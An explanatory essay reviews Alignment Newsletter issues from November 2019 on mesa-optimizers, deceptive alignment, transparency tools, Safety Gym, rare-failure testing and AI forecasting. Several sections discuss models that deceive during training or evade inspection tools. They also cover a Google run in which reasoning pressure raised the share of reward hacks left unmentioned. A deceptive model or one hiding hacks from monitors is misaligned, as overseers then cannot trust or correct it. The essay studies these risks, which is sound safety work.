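# The Alignment Newsletter in November 2019: Safety Gym, forecasting and the AI Impacts conversations

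## The newsletter and the month's arguments about alignment

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want. Alignment is distinct from capability. A travel assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a timetable lacks capability, while one that books the most expensive flight to earn a commission is misaligned, and would be worse if it were more capable. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, published the newsletter. Shah's index page, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), lists 173 issues, the earliest dated 9 April 2018. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, which reached issue #173 in July 2022.

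In November 2019 each issue opened with one or two highlights, then covered the rest of the week's reading under headings such as interpretability, forecasting, and strategy and policy. A typical entry had a summary and a separate opinion, each signed. Shah no longer wrote all of them, and contributors who signed as Asya, Flo, Matthew, Nicholas, Sudhanshu, Zach and Dan H wrote some. Some entries had no opinion, a few were only links, and some had two conflicting opinions. In Alignment Newsletter #72, for instance, Asya described a paper by Daniel Kasenberg and colleagues on teaching norms to machines as a novel alternative to inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people want from how they behave). Shah replied underneath that the paper was proposing better algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. The format lets readers distinguish a researcher's claims from the summariser's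 opinion of them, though the claims are still second-hand.

Issue #74 of the Alignment Newsletter came out on 20 November 2019. At weekly intervals, #72 and #73 would have come out on 6 and 13 November, and #75 on 27 November. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI Alignment Research Overview* led #72, and #73 led with a method by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues for estimating the probability of rare catastrophic failures. Paul Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* led #74, and #75 opened with MuZero, a program that mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Shah's newsletter covered two other bodies of work from the same period later. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of environments for measuring how safely an agent learns, appeared on 21 November and was summarised in #76 on 4 December. Summaries of four conversations between the research group AI Impacts and researchers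 who were relatively optimistic about AI risk appeared in #80, on 2 January 2020.

Many of the systems in these issues were trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent acts by trial and error and training adjusts it to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The developers may write a reward that fails to capture what they want, which is a failure of outer alignment. Even if the reward does capture it, training may produce an agent that pursues something else, which is a failure of inner alignment.

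In the talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah explained the inner failure by describing a search for a Python program that plays tic-tac-toe. Early on, the search finds programs with useful habits, such as always opening in the centre square. Later it finds minimax, which itself searches the possible moves for the best one. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network scores well, is also a search, and it might likewise find a network that runs its own search. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer. On the training examples, its objective should lead to much the same behaviour as the training objective, because training selected it for that, but nothing guarantees that the behaviour will match elsewhere. If Shah's tic-tac-toe program had to play Connect Four, it might keep looking for three in a row and lose.

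The worst case is a deceptive model, which has its own objective and behaves well during training because doing so serves that objective, for example by helping the model avoid correction. Behavioural tests then reveal little, because a deceptive model and an aligned one act alike during the test. In 2019 this was a hypothesis. Shah called mesa-optimization by gradient descent plausible but offered no observed case.

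The other highlight of #75 was a question-and-answer session with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called the ideas in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, extremely important, and Shah strongly agreed. Asked why MIRI pursued its research agenda, Shlegeris said that machine learning as usual will produce inner alignment failures that nobody can easily fix. Shah disagreed, but warned that Shlegeris may have been describing MIRI's beliefs rather than his own. Both also thought that people who work on alignment have radically different pictures of what the problem is. The two overviews of the field that led #72 and #74 support this view.

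### Two maps of the field

Steinhardt wrote his overview as an update to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems then more than three years old. He divided the remaining technical work into four parts. Technical alignment covers the conceptual and engineering problems that stand between current methods and an aligned system. Detecting failures means building tools to assess a system before it does harm, such as visualisations of what a network has learned and datasets that stress-test it. Methodological understanding means having best practices backed by experience, and system-building means combining all of this when many engineers work on one large system.

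Most of the document concerns technical alignment. That part starts with out-of-distribution robustness, meaning whether a system still performs well when the world no longer resembles its training data. Steinhardt gave this more weight than *Concrete Problems* had, partly because transformative AI would itself change the world, perhaps quickly. He then covered reward learning (getting human values into the system in a form that survives heavy optimisation) and scalable reward generation (finding sources of labels and oversight once tasks become too hard for people to judge). The remaining topics are conservative action, such as a fallback routine for when the system is uncertain, and counterfactual reasoning. Dan H, who summarised the overview, thought that out-of-distribution robustness mostly needed time and continued effort, whereas value learning and transparency still lacked groundwork.

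Christiano drew a tree with the aim of making AI go well at the top and three branches below it: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its impacts. The alignment branch includes the "alignment tax", the extra technical burden of building an aligned system rather than one that is merely capable. The term is useful because it frames part of the problem as one of incentives. Developers may accept a low tax unprompted, but if the tax is high, somebody has to lower it through research or make developers willing to accept it, and policy then matters as much as technical work.

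Steinhardt puts robustness first in the list of alignment problems, whereas Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, read Christiano's tree as making the robustness of a system's capabilities a lesser concern, and broadly agreed. Shah asked which technical work adds most to long-term safety in particular, rather than to making AI better in general, and answered that it was finding out how to give powerful systems the right motivation. Shah hoped that a system trying to do what people want would check with them before taking an unusual and irreversible action, so its mistakes should do less harm. Shah made an exception for the motivation itself, which must hold up in new situations. For that, the field may still need verification, transparency, and adversarial training, in which an opponent searches for situations where the model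 behaves badly so that its trainers can penalise that behaviour.

The argument depends heavily on the hope that a well-motivated system will check before taking an irreversible step. To do so, the system must recognise that the step is irreversible and that the situation is unusual, and the ability to recognise unusual situations tends to fail outside the training distribution. Steinhardt listed conservative fallback as a separate research problem, which suggests that he did not expect good motives alone to produce it. Shah's ordering is more persuasive for very capable systems, the ones Shah had in mind, since these would presumably recognise when a situation exceeded their abilities. It is less reassuring about weaker systems that people put in charge of something dangerous. Shah also cautioned that the tree suits systems that learn and might suit powerful deductive algorithms less well.

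On policy, Shah distinguished work that helps society pay technical taxes from work that helps it handle the impacts of AI, and said that better coordination often helps with both. The example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in stages during 2019, smallest version first, out of concern about misuse. That concern gave researchers time to develop ways of detecting synthetic text, which helps pay the tax, and got them to coordinate on when to withhold a model, which helps handle the impacts.

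The last and largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November, and #73 summarised the accompanying report by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. They had found that GPT-2 could produce reasonably convincing text that is hard to detect, and that further training could adapt it to propaganda. They had seen no evidence of misuse, but if the text is hard to detect, that is weak evidence that none occurred. Shah granted that the outcome was consistent with a cynical reading, that OpenAI had been generating hype about a model that predictably posed no great danger, but he was glad that people had begun to think about publication norms before dangerous models existed. The episode probably had some value as a rehearsal, but it is thin evidence that laboratories can coordinate, since a single company chose to hold back its own product and gave up little by doing so.

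### Whether transparency tools can catch a deceptive model

If a deceptive model passes every behavioural test, the natural next step is to look inside it. Steinhardt classed tools for doing this under detecting failures, and Shah wanted them for inner alignment. The fullest case for them in these issues came from Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, who was known for working out what individual parts of image-recognition networks respond to. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, described Olah's views in a post, which Matthew Barnett summarised for #72.

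Olah saw four uses for transparency:

- auditing, in which researchers inspect a trained network and catch problematic reasoning in it;
- deliberate design, in which they understand why a structure works and build accordingly, instead of treating machine learning as a black box;
- training for transparency, in which they reward a model for reasoning that people can follow, much as a teacher gives marks for the working as well as the answer;
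- "microscope AI", in which people study a model to learn what it has discovered about the world and then act on the knowledge themselves, so that the model need not act at all.

Olah expected people to disagree most about whether good transparency would remain possible as models grew more complex. Olah guessed that more advanced models would become easier to read, because they would use crisper concepts, closer to human ones. That month, MuZero gave some reason to doubt this. Nicholas, who summarised it for #75, liked systems that plan with an explicit model of their environment, because a programmer can normally see what states the system plans to pass through. MuZero lacks this advantage, because its internal states need not mean anything to a human reader. But this results from how its designers trained it, so it is only weak evidence that complexity itself makes models harder to read.

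Barnett gave a favourable opinion in #72, calling transparency tools his best guess at how to avoid deception, mainly through auditing and training for transparency. Two issues later, Shah summarised Barnett's own post, *Will transparency help catch deception? Perhaps not*, which makes the opposite case. Barnett argued that a deceptive model can adapt to fool the tools, and that developers need something closer to a deception checker, trained end to end and about as smart as the model it examines, so that the model cannot outwit it.

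The objection covers two different processes. A model might reason that somebody is inspecting it and disguise its thoughts, which requires skill at deception. Or training might penalise whatever the tool flags, and gradient descent might then settle on a network that does the same thing without setting off the tool, which requires no scheming. The checker proposed as a remedy needs reliable examples of deception to learn from, and it is another trained network whose inner workings nobody has verified.

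Issue #72 also covered experiments with human participants by the research organisation Ought, which gave some evidence of how hard it is to judge a clever deceiver. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert who had been given many advantages. Ought had hoped that participants would find general strategies for getting at the truth, such as splitting every answer into separate claims and asking for the evidence for each. They did not do so on their own, and malicious experts sometimes won because of avoidable mistakes. Shah thought the work too exploratory for large conclusions, but it gives little support to the idea that a judge's intelligence is enough.

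Hubinger replied to Barnett in a comment that the tools only have to stop a model from becoming deceptive, not detect every possible deception in every possible model. Shah sided with Hubinger. If deception develops gradually, the model goes through a stage when it is still bad at hiding it, and a fairly modest tool could detect it then. The argument depends on this gradual development, because a model that became a perfect deceiver in one jump would never go through that stage.

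Another post by Hubinger in the same issue describes a case that the reply does not cover. In "suboptimality deceptive alignment", deception would help the model reach its objective, but the model has not yet realised this. There is no deception to find or prevent during training, but the model may realise after deployment that deception would help. Tools could still help if they revealed the mistaken objective, but that is harder than detecting early signs of deception.

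### A training run at Google

Seven years later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave figures that bear on the exchange, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The passage describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, meaning that what the model wrote on the way to its answer affected how training adjusted it. Google tracked reward hacks, which are solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed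 roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the model to mention hacking less.

The 61% is a count of vocabulary and should not be read as a count of hacks. If the 26% is a fair guide to how much hacking grew, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose fourfold, from about 11 to about 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse, though reading the reasoning for each hack would still have revealed most of them.

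Stuart Armstrong had described the pattern in a post that #75 summarised. He imagined an AI told to raise atmospheric pressure, as measured by the world's barometers, which builds a small pressurised dome around each barometer. The written reasoning in Google's run corresponds to the barometers in his example. Training put pressure on the reasoning and certain words became rarer there, but nothing in the figures suggests that the model had a hidden objective or meant to mislead anyone. The result supports the part of Barnett's objection that concerns training pressure, and leaves open whether a deceptive model would deliberately outwit an inspector.

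Olah, moreover, was talking about tools that examine the network itself, meaning the activity of its units and the connections between them, where the computation that produces a hack has to take place in some form. A model's written reasoning is part of its output, and the model can change that text while reaching the same answer by much the same route. To hide a hack from Olah's tools, it would have to change how it computes or represents the hack, which is presumably harder than leaving out a word. Google's figures cannot show how much harder. Cheng also pointed out that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, so the figures may not fully apply to other models' written reasoning either.

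Hubinger's reply depends largely on what developers do with a tool's readings. If they turn the readings into a penalty, they risk the same result, and the smarter checker Barnett wanted would put the same pressure on the model. If they only inspect the readings and then fix the reward or the training data, the model gets far less direct help in evading the tool. This supports auditing and counts against the cruder forms of training for transparency, the two uses Barnett had liked best in #72.

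## Experiments and an accident report on avoiding failures

The exchange about deception rested almost entirely on argument, but researchers could already run experiments on a simpler problem, safe exploration. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without making mistakes that are unacceptable even once. OpenAI gave the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first it may flail at random and hit somebody nearby. A barrier would prevent that, but barriers are harder to build around a system that works in varied surroundings.

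Most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, where a collision harms nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world, because they thought simulators would fall short for very complex systems and for interaction with people. They made this prediction in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym.

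### Constraints instead of penalties

Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL as the standard way to state the problem. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. J_R(π) is the total reward the policy can expect in one episode, a single run of the task. J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect, where cost is a separate number that counts unsafe events. The agent should then

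maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the developers choose.

The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. OpenAI's announcement illustrated the problem with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose that a reckless car completes ten trips an hour with one collision, that a careful car completes six with none, and that each trip pays 10. With any fine below 40, the reckless car earns more. To set the fine correctly, the developers would have to know how many extra trips reckless driving allows, and they usually find that out only by training the car. If they set the fine far too high, the car may learn only to stay parked. In constrained RL, they instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

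The Lagrangian method does the adjusting. It trains the policy to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d), where λ is the current price of a unit of cost, and updates the price as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the penalty λ changes. In a made-up example, the limit is d = 25, the measured cost is J_C = 60, η = 0.01 and λ is currently 0.5. The agent is 35 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.35 to 0.85, and each unsafe event now cancels 0.85 units of reward. If the cost later falls to 10, the agent is 15 under the limit and λ drops to 0.70. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe events.

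Ray and colleagues also argued that a fixed penalty ignores accidents during training and that constraints solve this. That is true of their problem statement but less true of the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty only after the agent has exceeded the limit. The limit also applies to the average cost per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each step adds at most one unit of cost, a policy that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes and unsafely at every step of the fortieth has an average cost of 25. Limiting an average may be acceptable for minor damage such as scraped paint, but it can't specify that a robot must not kill anyone.

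### Safety Gym and what replaced it

Safety Gym offers three simulated robots. Point moves in a plane with separate controls for turning and driving, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing the highlighted button among several, or pushing a box to a target. The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the ground), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

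Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no constraints, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 benchmark environments, and Level 2 is much more crowded. Ray and colleagues recommended three measures: the final policy's average reward per episode, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of the training run divided by the number of steps. They ranked any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it. They acknowledged that the cost rate has flaws, since a long run can average away a bad start.

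They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, and a Lagrangian version of each. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty at every update to stay within the limit. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1. Excess cost is how far the final policy exceeded the limit.

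| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions removed nearly all the excess cost but gave up at least two-thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but broke the limit in almost every environment. This contradicted an earlier result by Achiam, who introduced CPO with colleagues in 2017. He is fairly credible here because he is reporting that his own method lost.

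The averages hide large differences between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward with Point but only 5% with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo, although the unconstrained algorithms had taught the same robot to walk. A robot that hardly gets anywhere also runs into very little, so a low cost on Doggo is poor evidence that an algorithm can learn to act safely.

Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues published in 2023, became the most widely used benchmark of this kind. Like Safety Gym, it runs simulations mostly on ordinary processors, which makes experiments slow. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the whole training loop onto graphics processors. On three tasks the benchmarks share, CRAX's peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate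 it would have taken close to a year on the older benchmark.

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe RL methods on all of them, with the same limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian was again the safest, staying within the limit in 96% of cases and in every case at the two harder levels. But it had the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 cases. P3O had the highest reward most often, in eight cases, but stayed within the limit in 71%. So the trade-off seen in 2019 was still there in June 2026. When the agents learned from camera images instead of readings of their own state and surroundings, every method the researchers tried earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

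CRAX also gives reasons to treat the older figures with caution. Changing a single setting of the underlying algorithm raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on one pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, so some of its overly cautious behavior may come from poor tuning. Ray and colleagues had tuned their algorithms by hand and warned that better settings might exist. They also ran each experiment only three times. With three runs on CRAX, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score, and with five it was 22%. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods on excess cost is too large for these problems to explain, but small differences in single environments are weak evidence.

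### What a count of violations measures

Flo, who summarised Safety Gym for #76, was excited about it and expected its clear formulation, ready-made environments and OpenAI's prestige to draw more machine learning researchers into safe exploration. Flo noted that constraints may only move the difficulty of specification from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues had raised this objection themselves. They answered that developers can learn cost functions from human feedback, just as they learn rewards, and that prohibitions transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Flo was also somewhat optimistic, reasoning that people often think in terms of limits rather than exact trade-offs, but wondered whether constrained RL would produce more examples of the "nearest unblocked strategy", where an agent forbidden from one harmful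 action takes the most similar action that is still allowed.

Shah's opinion in the same issue was less enthusiastic. He argued that an untrained policy has to violate the constraints to learn what they are, unless it gets that information from elsewhere, such as from a human overseer who blocks dangerous actions. This counts against the prospect, raised in OpenAI's announcement, of a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues largely conceded the point for standard algorithms that keep no memory of past experience, which must keep having accidents to learn from them. Shah also doubted that the problem mattered much in the long term, because he worried more about an AI system that works against people than about one that has not yet learned what they dislike.

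Hubinger had a different complaint, which he and Shah debated in the comments on one of Hubinger's posts. Engineers usually add exploration from outside, for instance by making the agent occasionally take a random action. Hubinger thought it fairly easy to make this safe on average. If the policy is safe without the random actions, the engineers only need an environment where random actions rarely do harm. He worried about a model that has learned to explore for itself, as a mesa-optimizer might, because the information helps it reach its own objective. He saw constraints as largely part of outer alignment, since they are another way to specify what the developers want.

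Shah replied that Safety Gym counts violations across all of training, which fits what machine learning researchers mean by safe exploration, that the agent makes no accidental mistakes. The policies trained there are not mesa-optimizers, so they do no exploration of their own that could be measured. Shah also could not see how a model would learn to explore across episodes when training rewards it only for what happens within each one. Hubinger answered that an agent with a fixed objective would want training to make it better at pursuing that objective, and would explore accordingly.

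They disagreed less about the measure itself. Shah agreed that "accidental mistake" is a poor concept for powerful systems, because it means judging the agent from the standpoint of an engineer outside it, and he defended it only for current systems. A violation count gives the same score to a robot that breaks a vase by accident and one that breaks it to see whether anybody reacts. This doesn't matter for the robots in Safety Gym, which could not do the second. For a model with its own objective, whether the violation was deliberate would matter more than the violation itself, and the count would not include that. The exchange ended without settling whether such a model would explore across episodes, and experiments in Safety Gym could not have settled it.

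### Finding rare failures

Even for accidents, an average is a bad guide when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Developers need to know whether a trained agent fails once in a million runs or once in a billion, and ordinary testing is too slow to establish this. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagined a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million safe miles. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. Their method for avoiding so much testing is an example of what Steinhardt called detecting failures.

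An agent fails often early in training, and its developers already have records of those failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict how likely the agent is to fail from any given starting situation. The network also takes the stage of training as an input, so it can learn that later agents fail less. Its predicted probabilities may be wrong for the final agent, but this does little harm as long as it ranks dangerous situations above safe ones.

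To find a failure, the tester draws many starting situations, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate how often the agent fails, the tester uses importance sampling to correct for having picked hard cases. This weights each failure by the probability of its starting situation in normal use divided by the probability of that situation in the test.

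Suppose one starting state in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails once in 1,000 runs from such a state and never from the others. The true failure rate is one in a million, so it takes about a million random runs to produce one failure. If the tester instead draws dangerous states half the time, each failure gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 start from dangerous states, and one of those should fail. The estimated failure rate is then 0.002 / 2,000, which is again one in a million.

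A tester who trusted the predictor completely would draw only the states it rates as dangerous. Including other states partly guards against the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor rates a dangerous state as nearly safe, the tester will seldom draw it, and any failure there will carry a very large weight. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but a single short test will usually give one that is too low.

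Uesato and colleagues tried the method on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Testing it at random for as many episodes as it had trained would have had about a one in fifteen chance of finding no falls. The predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The reductions were smaller for estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, from 11,000 episodes to 750 for the car and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid.

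The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to its predecessors' failures. Nicholas, who summarised the work for #73, found this plausible but worried about more capable agents. An agent that learns late in training how to start a car can suddenly cause a catastrophe in any situation where a car is available, and its earlier failures would not help predict this. Uesato and colleagues accepted that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like earlier ones.

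Uesato and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting situations from which the agent had failed in training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to cope with those situations and still fell in others. The learned predictor did better because it generalises from old failures to similar situations, but that does not help with an ability the earlier agents lacked, or with a deceptive model that behaves well throughout training. The researchers could check their estimates by running the humanoid for 20 million episodes, but developers who need the method because testing is expensive will not be able to do this.

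### Outside the simulator

Both lines of work took place in simulation, and two other items in the November issues bear on how far such results carry over to the real world. The first was OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), which reported that the neural networks had trained entirely in simulation. OpenAI used domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics so widely that the real world should look like one more variation. The hand could cope with disturbances absent from its training, such as prods from a stuffed giraffe.

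In #72, Shah summarised Alex Irpan's discussion of the result. Irpan thought that randomization deserved less credit than it seemed to. OpenAI had the simulated hand solving the cube within about two months, by July 2017. The real hand took another year to manipulate a wooden block, and over a year more to manage the cube. OpenAI put much work into making the simulator more accurate, which tripled the number of successes on a test of rotating one face. Irpan saw two possible outcomes for robotics. Either researchers build rich simulators and use huge amounts of computation in them, or simulation only ever gives robots a start before they learn from real data. Shah strongly agreed with the analysis.

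In Irpan's second outcome, robots learn in the real world and safe exploration becomes urgent, as Ray and colleagues had assumed. Safe exploration matters less in the first outcome, because the accidents happen in software. The cube is only weak evidence for either outcome, but it shows that a good score in a simulator can come years before a working robot, and the same is presumably true of a good safety score.

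The second item was a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. Zach summarised it for #74 of Shah's newsletter. The car could detect her in the dark with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but it did not slow down before the impact. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crossing. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier movements to plan the car's path. When it detected a danger, it delayed planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the human operator took over. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 17 metres in that time.

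Uber had added the delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Zach had a little sympathy for this, since sudden manoeuvres in traffic can also cause accidents, but he regarded the other decisions as plain mistakes, including Uber's choice to switch off Volvo's built-in safety features. After the crash, Uber turned those features back on, removed the delay, and made the software keep its path predictions when an object's classification changed. The NTSB reported no increase in false alarms. Because Uber made the changes together, this does not prove that the delay had been useless, but it suggests that Uber could have limited false alarms more safely.

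The one-second delay resembles the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues argued against. Engineers settled a trade-off between two dangers in advance, apparently without knowing the consequences. A constraint on late braking might have exposed the problem if the tests had included someone crossing where the software did not predict a pedestrian. The method of Uesato and colleagues has the same requirement. It searches only starting situations drawn from a distribution that the developers specify, so even a perfect search will not find the failure that killed Herzberg if that distribution contains no jaywalkers.

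## Forecasting from trends, surveys and game-playing systems

How urgent these problems are depends on how soon AI systems become much more capable. The easiest thing to measure is an input, the computation ("compute") that developers use to train a single model. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated this figure for well-known results since 2012. In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues added data going back to 1959, and Shah summarised their addendum in Alignment Newsletter #73.

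### Training compute

From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend in the power of computer chips. After 2012 it doubled every 3.5 months, according to #73. Over six years, doubling every two years multiplies compute by 2³, or 8, while doubling every 3.5 months gives 20.6 doublings and multiplies it by about 1.6 million. OpenAI now gives the later doubling time as 3.4 months, which raises the six-year factor to about 2.4 million. Errors of this size are likely when extrapolating such a trend over a long period.

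The addendum also seemed relevant to "AI winters", the periods when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed, because its curve shows no dip during them. In #74 Shah called his first summary of this point true but misleading. The data count only compute used to train models, which mattered less in earlier AI research. They leave out Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of positions. The curve would not show a winter that shut down projects of that kind.

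Even if an AI winter had slowed training itself, the slowdown might not be visible in the data, because OpenAI aimed to get the points before 2012 right only to within an order of magnitude. If growth had stopped for six years, compute would have been a factor of eight below the trend, which is less than the possible error in a single point.

Growth since then has been fast, but slower than OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* covers models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, doubling every five months, a rate equivalent to a factor of about 22,000 over six years. OpenAI's period ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large training run, which probably made its trend steeper. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected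 the growth of training compute to slow.

Cost alone made some slowdown likely. OpenAI believed the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, and estimated that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If spending started at $5 million and grew tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over five years. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would delay this by only about a year.

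All these figures are for single training runs. They don't measure the total capacity of the world's AI chips, because companies divide their chips among many runs and use a large share of them to serve customers. OpenAI chose compute per model as the measure most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Forecasters still couldn't use it to predict when a particular ability would arrive, because nobody knew in 2019 how much compute that ability would take.

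### Asking the experts

One way around that gap is to ask people who build AI systems. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), which Shah also summarised in #73, describes a poll of fellows of the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had the association send 193 of them a single question about when "we will achieve" superintelligence. The question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

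Only 80 of the 193 people surveyed (41%) answered, though the newsletter's percentages read as if all of them had. None expected superintelligence within the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Three-quarters therefore expected superintelligence eventually, but "more than 25 years" covers both the 2040s and dates centuries later.

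Etzioni took the result as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had asked only about timing. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They pointed to a survey in which Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

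Ten years after Etzioni's poll, some forecasters expected something close to superintelligence very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All six authors thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That bar is somewhat lower than Bostrom's, but a date before 2028 falls in the bracket that six of Etzioni's 80 respondents chose.

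The update is the judgement of a small group of colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers would be. Unlike Etzioni's respondents, they gave their reasons. The main one was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

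METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it, and at the low end the case for a sudden revision would be much weaker. The group also ran several simple extrapolations. Most gave 2027 and one gave mid-2028, but some used data from the same company, so they are only partly independent checks.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dates that shift by a year or more within months are best read as a summary of the latest evidence.

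### AlphaStar

In 2019, much of the evidence that people argued over came from games. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time while seeing only part of the map. An earlier version had beaten two professionals in December 2018, but many observers thought it won because it controlled its units with inhuman speed and accuracy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a new version that played the full game under limits on its speed that a professional player had approved.

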